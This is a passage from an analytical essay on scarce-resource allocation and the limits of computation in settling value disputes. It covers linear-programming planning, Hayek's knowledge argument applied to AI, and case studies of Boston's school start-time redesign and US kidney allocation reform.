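In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson extend the case for lotteries to predictive software. They argue that ranking people by a prediction and serving those at the top ignores the claims of everyone just below the cut-off. The prediction is also uncertain, so a candidate with an estimated 71% chance of benefiting may have no better claim than one with a 70% chance.

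They also worry that the same people may be rejected everywhere. If three programmes use the same score, an applicant rejected by one will probably be rejected by all three. If each programme instead ran its own lottery and gave her an even chance, she would miss out on all three only one time in eight.

A lottery suits the kidney exchange because both versions of the software matched about the same share of pairs. Using the scores therefore produced no extra transplants. It shifted chances from older patients and heavy drinkers to others, and someone who thinks all patients have equal claims would rather break the ties at random. The case of Alice and Betty is harder because giving them equal chances means losing nine expected years of life.

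### When people dispute the procedure

Someone who loses can rightly object that choosing the procedure was itself a value judgement, and no one can justify a procedure by using that same procedure. Suppose three of the board's five members want to decide by simple majority and two want to require two-thirds. The board will keep whichever rule it already uses, because three votes out of five are enough to keep a simple-majority rule but not enough to replace a two-thirds rule.

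The objection isn't fatal, because the procedure only has to produce a decision, even if the disagreement continues. People can disagree about the best plan and still share a reason to accept a way of choosing one. Refusing every procedure isn't neutral, since the places would then stay empty or whoever configures the software would fill them. Anyone who rejects a procedure should therefore propose an alternative that the others have reason to accept.

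That is hard to do against equal votes, because no member has a record of being right about weights that would justify extra votes. With fair process, people are likely to dispute which reasons are relevant, such as whether a kidney patient's past drinking should count. Appeals let them reopen that question. If they never agree, the minority loses the assurance Daniels offered and has only the equal vote. With a lottery, people can disagree over who may enter and with what chances. Equal chances are the easiest to defend when nobody can show that one claim is stronger, but Betty can say that her claim is stronger.

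This reply is weakest when everyone can see which plan a procedure will select. Ada, Ben and Cleo know one another's rankings, so choosing the order of the votes amounts to choosing between A, B and C. They could draw the order at random, which would give each plan a one-in-three chance. They could also fix the procedure before the staff produce next year's figures, while none of them knows whom it will favour.

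Repeated decisions make losing easier to accept. Cleo may win next year, and a home-care applicant who misses a place can apply again. Alice has only one week to live, so she can't expect a later decision to make up for this one, and the reasons for the procedure have to be good enough without that prospect.

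## What more computing power can and cannot decide

Computers already help people find the best plan for a chosen objective and work out what an objective would lead to. Both tasks get easier as computing power grows. Choosing the objective by computer would remove the need for votes or lotteries, but this task is harder to hand over because a machine that compares objectives needs a standard for comparing them.

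### Finding the best plan for a given objective

Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939, finds the most valuable combination of outputs that limited resources allow:

$$\text{maximise } v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le x, \; y \ge 0$$

Here *y* lists how much of each output to produce, *v* lists what a unit of each output is worth, *x* lists how much of each resource is available, and *C* lists how much of each resource a unit of each output uses. The method assumes that value and resource use both rise in proportion to output.

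Suppose a care service has 100 staff hours and 70 car trips. A nursing visit takes two staff hours, a help visit takes one, and each visit uses one trip.

| Value of a nursing visit and a help visit | Best plan (nursing, help) | Gain from one more staff hour | Gain from one more trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 30, 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 2 | 50, 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 70 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns show shadow prices, the extra value that one more unit of a resource would produce. When the value of a nursing visit rises from 3 to 5, the shadow price of a trip falls to zero, because the service stops making help visits and has trips to spare. Shadow prices help a planner who already has an objective, but they can't determine what the objective should be.

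The statistician Cosma Shalizi considered whether the Soviet Union could have planned its whole economy this way. His essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) starts from the best guarantee then available, under which the number of steps is proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* is the number of constraints and $\varepsilon$ is the error the planner will tolerate. Solving time therefore grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$, and a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

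According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983. To account for transport, a plan also has to distinguish a coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow. With 1,000 locations, which Shalizi thought very conservative, the plan has 12 billion variables. In 2012, good software on an ordinary desktop computer needed a few minutes to solve a problem with about 12 million variables. Even if it needed only one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, the full plan would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly 1,000 years.

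Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, since loosening $\varepsilon$ from one in a million to one in a thousand only halves the time. Setting the right prices and leaving the rest to firms doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knows, computing those prices is as hard as computing the plan. Splitting the economy into 1,000 separate problems would cut the time to 1,000 seconds on Shalizi's figures. But the planners of the separate parts would compete for the same workers and materials, much as firms do, and would need something like a market to coordinate them.

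### What solvers handled in 2025 and 2026

Shalizi's hardware figures are out of date. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested Google's solver PDLP on eleven problems with up to 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients, the numbers that link variables to constraints. On a single machine, it solved eight to within 1% of the optimum in at most six days. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solving a problem with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors.

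Both solvers avoid the computationally intensive algebra behind the older guarantee. They keep a draft plan and a draft set of prices. In each round they shift the plan towards outputs worth more than the resources they use, then raise the price of any resource the plan overuses. Each round takes little computation, but some problems need a great many rounds.

The 13.6 billion variables slightly exceed the number in Shalizi's Soviet problem, but the two problems are not equally hard. Deza and colleagues generated theirs artificially, with only 2 million constraints and about three coefficients per variable. A Soviet planner would need at least 12 billion constraints, one for each product in each place. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same solver took ten minutes on a problem with 1.2 billion variables. On older chips, it took eight hours on a problem with 32 million variables,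 and it failed on another problem of that size.

The new results therefore weaken the objection from computing time but do not eliminate it. Shalizi had allowed for this, since he described his formula as an upper limit and said that problems with a helpful structure might take less time.

### Cockshott's claim

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who supports socialist planning, had argued that the calculation was already feasible. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's 1990 paper solved an easier problem. That paper took the desired outputs as given and worked out the inputs they required.

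Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and the plan calls for 100 tonnes of steel. That steel needs 50 tonnes of coal, which needs another 5 tonnes of steel, which needs another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals approach 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. If each product uses *k* others on average, the time for such a calculation grows only as

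$$k\,n \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

so an economy with 1,000 times as many products takes about 1,000 times as long. But Shalizi points out that the planners must already have decided how much of everything to produce and picked one method of producing each thing. If they can make steel with more coal and less labour, or the reverse, they have to compare coal with labour before they can call either method efficient. He acknowledges that Cockshott's later papers state the full optimisation problem, though he says they don't discuss how much longer it takes.

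Shalizi is right that adding up a plan's inputs is different from finding the best plan. Cockshott's broader conclusion, that computing time need not rule out planning, looks stronger now than in 2012. But some planning problems stay hard on any computer, so *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, a 2020 proposal for planning in physical units, goes too far in claiming that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

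### Yes-or-no choices

Linear programmes are convex, which means that if two plans are feasible, any mixture of them is too. A service that can make 50 nursing visits or 70 help visits can also make 25 nursing visits and 35 help visits. Fixed costs break this pattern. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and a runway however little it carries. The care service might similarly have to choose between opening a whole clinic and opening none, because half a clinic would be useless.

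If the service has 30 possible clinic sites, there are about a billion combinations to consider. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second would finish in about a second, but with 60 sites it would need 36 years. Good software can skip most of the combinations in many practical cases, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every problem of this kind. Relying on markets doesn't avoid the difficulty, because fixed costs also undermine the standard proof that competitive markets are efficient.

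Some voting rules are hard to compute for a similar reason. In 1876, Charles Dodgson proposed a rule for elections in which no option beats all the others. The winner is the option that needs the fewest changes in the voters' rankings to beat every other option head to head (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*). The Kemeny rule instead selects the collective ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, counted over every pair of options for every voter.

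Finding a Dodgson winner or a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, according to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). A method guaranteed to be fast on every election would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. The difficulty extends beyond a few contrived elections. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Xia and Zheng (2022) generated preferences partly at random and found that, in one class of models, the Kemeny rule remained hard while Dodgson's became easy.

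*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* concludes that such rules are unlikely to be useful in practice. That may be true for long lists of options, but Ada, Ben and Cleo's board has three plans and so only six possible rankings to check. Three of these tie for the fewest disagreements, with four each, so the Kemeny rule produces a three-way tie between A, B and C. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings, which a laptop can still check, but 20 have more than two quintillion. Deliberation can also make a Kemeny winner easy to find, however many options there are, if it leads people to see the options as lying along one line.

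A fast enough computer could find the Kemeny winner among 20 options, but it couldn't show that the board should prefer the Kemeny rule to Dodgson's or to the Borda rule that the food charity used.

### People with the same values who reason differently

Some disputes that look like clashes of values come from unfinished reasoning, and computing power is best suited to resolving these. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes two ways in which people save effort when they think about a moral problem. They limit breadth by treating many people or effects as one group, or limit depth by following consequences only a few steps ahead. Two people with identical values can then disagree because they saved effort in different ways.

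Their example is an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. To reduce polarisation, the platform can sanction the extremists alone, or the connector as well. Sanctioning the connector quickly stops extreme views from spreading to the moderates, but it also causes resentment that later spreads through all the connector's links. The table shows how the two policies score when a planner adds up their effects over different periods. Higher scores are better.

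| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| All future steps | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, a mistake that looking ten steps ahead avoids. Considering too few policies can cause the same mistake. If the planner puts the extremists and the connector in one category and treats them alike, it can't choose the better policy, however far ahead it looks.

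Kanwal and colleagues show how the two limits compete. If *b* is breadth and *H* is the number of steps ahead, they suppose that the cost of reasoning is

$$\text{Cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

When looking ahead takes most of the effort and *p* is 1, someone who doubles the number of groups and links she considers must halve how far ahead she looks. This formula was chosen for simplicity and wasn't tested on people.

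One member of the home-care board might compare plans by their effects on applicants over ten years. Another might also include the effects on relatives who now look after the applicants, but have time to consider only the first year. If both members care about the long-term effects on everyone, a computer could do the whole calculation without new data, and each would have a reason to accept the result. Aumann's theorem does not cover this kind of dispute, because it assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion their information supports.

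However, a person can also have a short horizon because they value the future less. The sanctions example counts each step 10% less than the one before. Someone who discounted the future steeply enough would still sanction the connector after seeing every consequence. The board could find out which kind of disagreement the two members have by applying the fixed-predictions test, using predictions that a computer worked out from facts they both already accept.

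Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that moral theories are ways of saving effort. On this account, utilitarians consider many people but pay limited attention to how they interact, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in depth. But saving effort doesn't fully explain why the theories disagree, because in the paper's own formulas the utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare and the contractualist considers only whoever does worst. Given Rosa and Tom's two schedules, the utilitarian would still pick X and the contractualist Y, even with nothing left to calculate. The paper acknowledges that people can disagree about welfare itself as well as about how to reason.

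### Agreement among many people about many quantities

Even people who reason perfectly may need a long time to agree on what an objective implies. Aaronson's limit on the length of a conversation assumed a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and considers *N* people or AI systems who have to agree on *M* quantities. He proves that they can get within $\varepsilon$ of one another, with an overall probability of failure of at most $\delta$, after a number of messages of order

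$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where *D* is the largest number of possible states of the world for any one of the quantities.

The first term arises because the agents start with different priors. Unlike Aaronson's limit, this one depends on the number of states. Ten yes-or-no facts about a programme produce 1,024 possible states, and 50 produce more than a quadrillion. Doubling *N*, the size of the group, multiplies the second term by 128. These are upper limits, so a particular group might finish much sooner. But Nayebi also proves a lower limit, from which he concludes that no method can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. The slowdown gets exponentially worse with limited computing power and noisy messages.

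Nayebi calls the *M* quantities "objectives", but everyone in his model receives the same ones. For the home-care board, one objective might be the number of healthy years that plan B would give the worst-off. As with Aumann's theorem, members who agreed on that number could still disagree about how much it should count. Faster computers and better protocols would help the board agree on the table. A small board with a short table is also far from Nayebi's worst cases.

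### Kantorovich's fixed assortment

Kantorovich's planning method seemed to avoid weights. Planners fix the proportions of goods they want, such as three nappies for every towel, and produce as much as possible in those proportions. If the care service wants three nursing visits for every four help visits, the answer is 30 nursing visits and 40 help visits. If it wants one for every four, the answer is 14 and 56.

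As Shalizi observes, this only moves the choice from the values to the proportions. In Shalizi's words, "The rule 'maximize the objective function' does not help pick an objective function." A planner who fixes the outputs and minimises the resources has the same problem. If the service can save a car trip by spending an extra staff hour on the bus, it has to decide how many staff hours a trip is worth.

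A company can use profit as its objective, at least in principle. But profit is a claim on goods that other people produce, so it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself. Shalizi first wrote that profit was what made planning possible in limited areas, but later accepted a reader's correction that other objectives could be just as clear.

The weights for an economy, which Nove called "planners' preferences", are hard to set for two reasons. First, there are too many of them. Setting 12 billion weights at one per second would take 380 years, and nobody has real preferences about most of them. The public could vote on a summary of the plan instead, but officials would then fill in the details, which also depend on values. Second, people disagree, so the planners need a way to combine conflicting preferences.

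For most allocation systems, only the disagreement is a serious obstacle. The lung score has fewer than a dozen weights, which a committee can discuss one by one. But even a short list can leave officials with real choices, such as whom to count as the worst-off.

### Searching over objectives

Having a machine choose the weights would not settle the disagreement, because somebody would still have to choose the measure used to compare them. The machine could try millions of sets of weights *w*, predict what each would lead to and keep the set that scores highest on some measure *G*(*w*). *G* would then be the real objective. Each home-care plan is the best on one criterion, so if *G* is one of the three criteria, choosing it decides which plan wins.

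A more neutral-looking standard is to choose a plan that does not score very badly under anyone's weights. The earlier table gives the three plans' scores under equal weights, weights favouring the worst-off and weights favouring total years. For each set of weights, the machine could calculate how far each plan falls short of the best one. The largest shortfall is 0.278 for A, 0.038 for B and 0.104 for C, so the machine would recommend B.

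That is useful advice, because B comes close to the best plan on all three views. But suppose a new member gives waiting order a weight of 0.8 and the other two criteria 0.1 each. B now falls short by 0.475 on her weights, and the machine recommends C. Somebody has to decide whose weights to include and whether to judge a plan by its largest shortfall or its average one. The result of a search for the weights that most residents would approve also depends on who counts as a resident and how to add up their approval.

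Computation can still improve a search like this by finding weights that contradict a member's own judgements about particular cases and showing her what she would have to change. It can also resolve a dispute when the parties share a higher standard. If the whole board agreed to use whatever weights best matched ten past decisions that every member endorsed, finding those weights would be a technical job. But two quite different sets of weights might match the decisions equally well, and the members would then need another reason to choose between them.

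People face the same regress. A board member who says that total years should count most can justify this with a principle, and that principle with another, but eventually she has to stop. The regress therefore doesn't show that people choose objectives better than machines would, or that no objective is correct. If there are moral facts, a very capable system might find an argument that everyone had missed. The board would then have to judge whether the argument was good. If it persuaded them, they would agree because of its reasons, not because of the size of the search that found it.

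### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Shalizi's calculation assumed that the planners had complete information. But the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the facts a planner needs are never available to a single mind. He was answering the economist Oskar Lange, who in the 1930s had replied to Mises's case for market prices that a planning board could set prices itself and adjust them when shortages or surpluses appeared.

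Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, may know which surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. This knowledge often changes before anyone could report it, and some of it is hard to put into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which applies Hayek's argument to ethical knowledge, stresses that he thought the nature of this knowledge made decentralised decisions necessary, not just more efficient.

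Hayek later added that competition is a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. This claim is stronger because it means that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act, so a planner couldn't find it even by collecting every record in the city. A nurse may find a better order for her visits only by trying several. An applicant may not know whether she minds having a stranger in the house until one arrives.

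### Whether AI answers Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can own and copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data at once. They model a headquarters with *N* local managers, which can process information about *K* of their sites. Once the local knowledge is transferable, central control is more efficient whenever

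$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without the headquarters. With ten managers and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, $\lambda$ has to be at least about 2.5 if the headquarters can process five sites, and at least 1.24 if AI lets it process all ten.

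They support this with examples from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to decide when its shops should mix dough and give out free samples. By 1991, Walmart was generating replenishment orders for each store centrally from sales data. These cases show that head offices can take over decisions that once depended on someone on the spot. But both companies bought and sold at market prices and could learn from customers who went elsewhere, so the examples don't show that anyone could run an economy that way.

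Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss opposing forces. AI may lack data on rare situations and struggle to predict unusual preferences, and distant controllers may react too slowly. They expect these limits to matter less as AI improves. People may also want a human to make certain decisions even if a machine would make them just as well, and no improvement in AI would remove that reason.

Their argument is strongest against Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. It has less force against his point about discovery, because sales data record what people have already done. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* proposes using machine learning to forecast demand, but only where consumption patterns change fairly slowly. An AI planner could make discoveries by running experiments, such as offering evening visits in one district, but somebody would still have to try the new service before the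 planner could learn whether it worked.

It is hard to compare planners and markets directly and fairly. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated economies of 150 sectors and measured eleven kinds of loss, including unmet essential demand, inequality and volatility. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for a market and 0.268 for a market with extra trading. The planner did better under every set of weights tested. If that result held in real economies, people who disagreed about how to weigh the eleven losses could still agree on planning.

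But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner used the full table of what each industry needs from the others, while the simulated firms didn't. In one typical economy, 41% of sectors had no firm. The program also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. It treated innovation as a penalty and didn't let anyone invent anything, so it can't test Hayek's claim about discovery.

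Most of this argument is about facts. Hayek and his critics disagree about what a central body can find out, but even a planner who knew everything about people's wants would have to decide whose wants came first. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central control is better when it produces a larger surplus, so the model takes the objective as given. Only Shalizi's argument about planners' preferences concerns values, and neither faster solvers nor better data settle it.

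If people discover what they value partly by living with a service, as Morozov argued about new technology, there may be no settled preference for a machine to learn in advance. Shalizi similarly argues that even a plan everyone supported would disappoint people, because they had guessed what they wanted, so planners need some way to hear from them afterwards. In a market, people give this feedback when they stop buying things.

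Market signals, however, also give some people's wants more weight than others', because people can bid only what they can afford. If the city sold its 100 home-care places to the highest bidders, it would learn a good deal about how much applicants wanted them, but it would also favour applicants with more money. The board could object to that without disputing Hayek's claims about knowledge.

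## What happened when school start times and organ transplants were optimised

Boston Public Schools and the American transplant network both worked with optimisation researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both left public records of what people objected to and why, so we can apply the fixed-predictions test to the disputes.

### Buses and start times in Boston

In 2016 Boston carried nearly 30,000 pupils to about 230 schools on 650 buses, at a cost of $120 million, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. The city's own schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three of them in a morning. This made routes and start times a single planning problem. Moving one school from 9:30 to 8:30 could require extra buses, because its usual buses might already be in use elsewhere at 8:30.

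In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) first optimised the bus routes while keeping start times fixed. For each school, their software assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into trips and prepares several alternative sets of trips. It then picks the combination across schools that lets the district reuse the most buses. In tests, considering just two alternatives per school improved the result by 20%, because the best routes for one school may leave its buses in the wrong place for the next.

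The new routes needed only 530 buses. To keep the transition smooth, the district removed just 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Boston kept the routes, probably because no one had to give up much. Families who disagreed about almost everything else could accept the same service for less money.

Choosing start times was harder. Testing one timetable properly means routing every bus again, and 125 schools have far too many possible timetables for that. The researchers therefore used a proxy for bus costs, based on how easily one bus can make two trips in a row. If the second trip can begin $\Delta t$ minutes after the first ends, the pair has a cost of

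$$c = -\left(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{\bar T}\right)$$

where $\bar T$ is the longest useful gap. With a $\bar T$ of 30 minutes, a gap of 6 minutes has a cost of −0.8 and a gap of 24 minutes a cost of −0.2. Longer gaps, and pairs that one bus couldn't make, cost zero. The software adds up these costs for every pair of schools, with a correction that spreads start times across the morning.

Bus costs are only one term in the full objective, a weighted sum whose weights the district sets. The software improves a timetable by changing a few schools at a time while holding the rest fixed. This method doesn't guarantee the best timetable, but when the aim was to save buses, it found a timetable that needed only 450.

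### What parents wanted

The district had other aims, and it began by surveying parents and school staff. According to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated start times at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They then averaged the scores for each school, giving parents twice the weight of staff, a ratio the district chose. Both steps involve value judgements. Rescaling treats a parent who slightly prefers 8:30 like one who would lose her job if school started at 9:30. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison again.

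Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but parents disagreed even within the same school. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Following people's preferences was also expensive. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on their satisfaction score could require dozens more buses.

The survey had lower response rates at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, so the researchers couldn't tell whether poorer families wanted different hours for their younger children, a question that became central a year later.

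The district stopped trying to maximise average satisfaction and adopted broader aims that had come up in its public meetings. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, savings to spend in classrooms, and equitable results. Officials had also considered "minimizing overall change in the system", but The Regulatory Review reports that they chose the other aims over it.

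### The timetable and its withdrawal

On 6 December 2017 Boston's School Committee unanimously approved a policy based on these aims, and the district announced the new times the next day. The Boston radio station WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools (84%) would change their hours. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The MIT team estimated that up to $18 million could go back into classrooms.

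To free buses for the later high schools, many elementary schools had to start earlier, some at 7:15. Seventeen would move by two hours or more, according to a city councillor's office cited in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan as fairer than the existing start times. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports his figures. In elementary schools, 10% of White pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early.

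In these figures, the gap closes because every group gets more early starts. QUEST, a parents' group, objected in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that families of every race would lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00, and asked whether a plan that spreads hardship equitably is a good plan. Yet The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 54% of every major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, more than before. Both claims can be true if the parents were counting only elementary pupils.

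One measure of equity in the researchers' framework has the same weakness. It is the squared difference between two groups' average costs, $(\bar c_1 - \bar c_2)^2$. If the cost is the share of pupils starting before 8:00, shares of 10% and 31% give 0.044, while 48% and 48% give zero, as do 5% and 5%. Other terms in the objective therefore have to distinguish start times that are good for both groups from those that are bad for both.

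More than 80 people signed up to speak against the plan at the committee's next meeting, and nearly 9,000 signed a petition. On 22 December Chang withdrew the timetable. He wrote that it would still support academic success but "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

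### What the objections were about

Some objections were factual. Parents feared that young children who got up at six would be exhausted by the afternoon, and Chang and members of the School Committee acknowledged that there was little research on the question. Neither side wanted young children to be exhausted, so a good study could have resolved this part of the dispute.

The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and so would find it harder to collect a child at 1:55 or pay for care until the end of the working day. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

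This was a criticism of the district's measurements. Its equity analysis compared start times by race, as if 7:15 were equally inconvenient for everyone. It used start times as a proxy for inconvenience, much as the health-care software used costs as a proxy for illness, and so understated the burden on poorer families. The survey might have revealed the mistake if more of those families had answered.

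Other objections were about values. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, said that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. She and four other councillors wrote that later high-school start times shouldn't come at the expense of elementary pupils.

If everyone had accepted that teenagers would sleep longer, that younger children would come to no harm, and that each family would face a known cost, the worry about exhaustion would have disappeared. The NAACP's objection would have depended on the cost, and the district could have met much of it by spending some of the savings on after-school care. But people could still have disagreed about whether a large gain for teenagers justified disrupting other families' routines, or whether sharing early starts equally was an improvement if everyone had more of them.

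A third group of objections was about the procedure. Members of the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* that the district had asked parents about later high-school times but not about earlier elementary ones. They also thought officials never meant to listen, because only a day passed between the vote and the announcement. Karp, in *BPS Parent*, quoted the saying, "You can’t get to a good place in a bad way." No forecast about sleep or buses would resolve this complaint, because it is about how the district made the decision.

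Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, first criticised the plan and later changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were White, in a district where about 15% of families were. He came to think that people would have judged the new schedule to be better on the whole if they had understood its aims, although he doubted that privileged families would have given up their good times voluntarily.

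Ito is probably right that the protests overrepresented families who lost out, since those who gained had little reason to demonstrate. But his prediction about what people would have thought is untested, and the NAACP's opposition is evidence that privilege alone doesn't explain the backlash. Someone can also understand all five aims and still reject the weights given to them.

The software did settle the factual question of what a new timetable would cost. The district hadn't known this for decades, so it had hardly been able to consider a change. Once officials could price the alternatives, they found they could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. But the calculation also set families against one another. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) points out that few parents had known that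 later high-school starts would mean earlier elementary starts. It calls the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could solve.

The district could have run the software again with a weight on stability, because the framework already allowed a penalty for each school moved from its existing time. The Regulatory Review suggests that parents who could have experimented with the model might have chosen more stability, and that this would have reduced equity. The software could have calculated the size of that reduction.

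### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, reports that they replaced the detailed model of bus costs with a rougher one. The rougher model produced a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes for the Boston software. They gave officials a spreadsheet of a few thousand affordable timetables, with boxes to tick for each constraint.

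By April 2021 the district had chosen new times for its 133 schools, and it saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey of elementary-school parents and staff a year later suggested that a majority approved. The researchers concluded that better interactive tools matter more than faster optimisation.

The comparison supports that advice only weakly, because much else was different. A new California law required later starts for older pupils, so schools could not keep the old timetable for long. The law also settled the question that had divided Boston most, which was whether teenagers' sleep was worth a large upheaval. Classes were online because of the pandemic, so families had fewer routines to disrupt.

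### Life years from kidney transplants

The American kidney reform took 11 years, from 2003 to 2014. Under the old rules, an elderly patient might receive a young donor's kidney that would outlast him, and a young patient might receive an old kidney and soon need another. The committee in charge considered ranking candidates by life years from transplant (LYFT). *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines this as expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one.

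Suppose a 25-year-old would live 35 more years with a kidney transplant and 15 without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with one and 6 without. Their scores are the years gained, 20 and 6, so the younger patient comes first however long the older one has waited. National simulations showed that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half, as Robinson and Rosenblat discuss in a talk for the research institute Data & Society.

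Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke against the idea at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007. He had delayed needing a transplant by looking after his health. Ranking by life years would penalise him for this, because he would be older when he needed one. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

By the fixed-predictions test, Grawe's objection is a disagreement about values, because he didn't claim that older patients would gain more years than the formula predicted. The objection has a factual element, since a rule like this might discourage people from delaying kidney failure. But he could still call the rule unfair even if it changed nobody's behaviour. The simulations showed everyone how many patients his objection applied to, but didn't weaken it.

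The debate also contained factual errors. MDedge's *The Perfect Match* corrected a rumour that nobody over 60 would get a kidney under a later version of the plan. Anyone who opposed the reform only for that reason could drop the objection. The original estimates of benefit also needed updating because they came from the 1990s, when a third of candidates were 55 or older. By 2021, more than half were.

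Robinson says that the committee abandoned a pure life-years rule after the Dallas meeting, but in September 2008 OPTN (2008) still asked for comments on a score that combined life years with kidney quality and time on dialysis. Life years were also a main topic of another public forum in 2009, according to a slide deck from UNOS (2013), the organisation that runs the matching system.

The committee then considered what became known as the 20/80 plan. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival, and the rest would go to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government thought this use of age would violate the Age Discrimination Act. By the end of 2011 the committee had dropped age matching. Simulations could not have resolved the government's objection, because it was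 to the use of age itself and not to the effects.

The system adopted in December 2014 kept the first half of the plan. Candidates in the top 20% for expected survival get priority for the top 20% of kidneys, and waiting time decides much of the remaining allocation. The reform also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later. This helped people with poor access to health care, and the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

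People who accepted this compromise hadn't necessarily changed how much weight they gave each goal. Supporters of life years got a better match between long-lasting kidneys and patients expected to live long, while supporters of waiting time kept most of the queue. *Fixing a Mismatch* has since renewed the argument for age-aligned allocation. It also criticises the survival score, which gives the same 36% to a 27-year-old diabetic with two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis as to a 64-year-old who hasn't started dialysis. Even if both survival forecasts are correct, the younger patient stands to lose more years of life. A better forecast wouldn't settle whether the committee should use expected survival or years of life lost.

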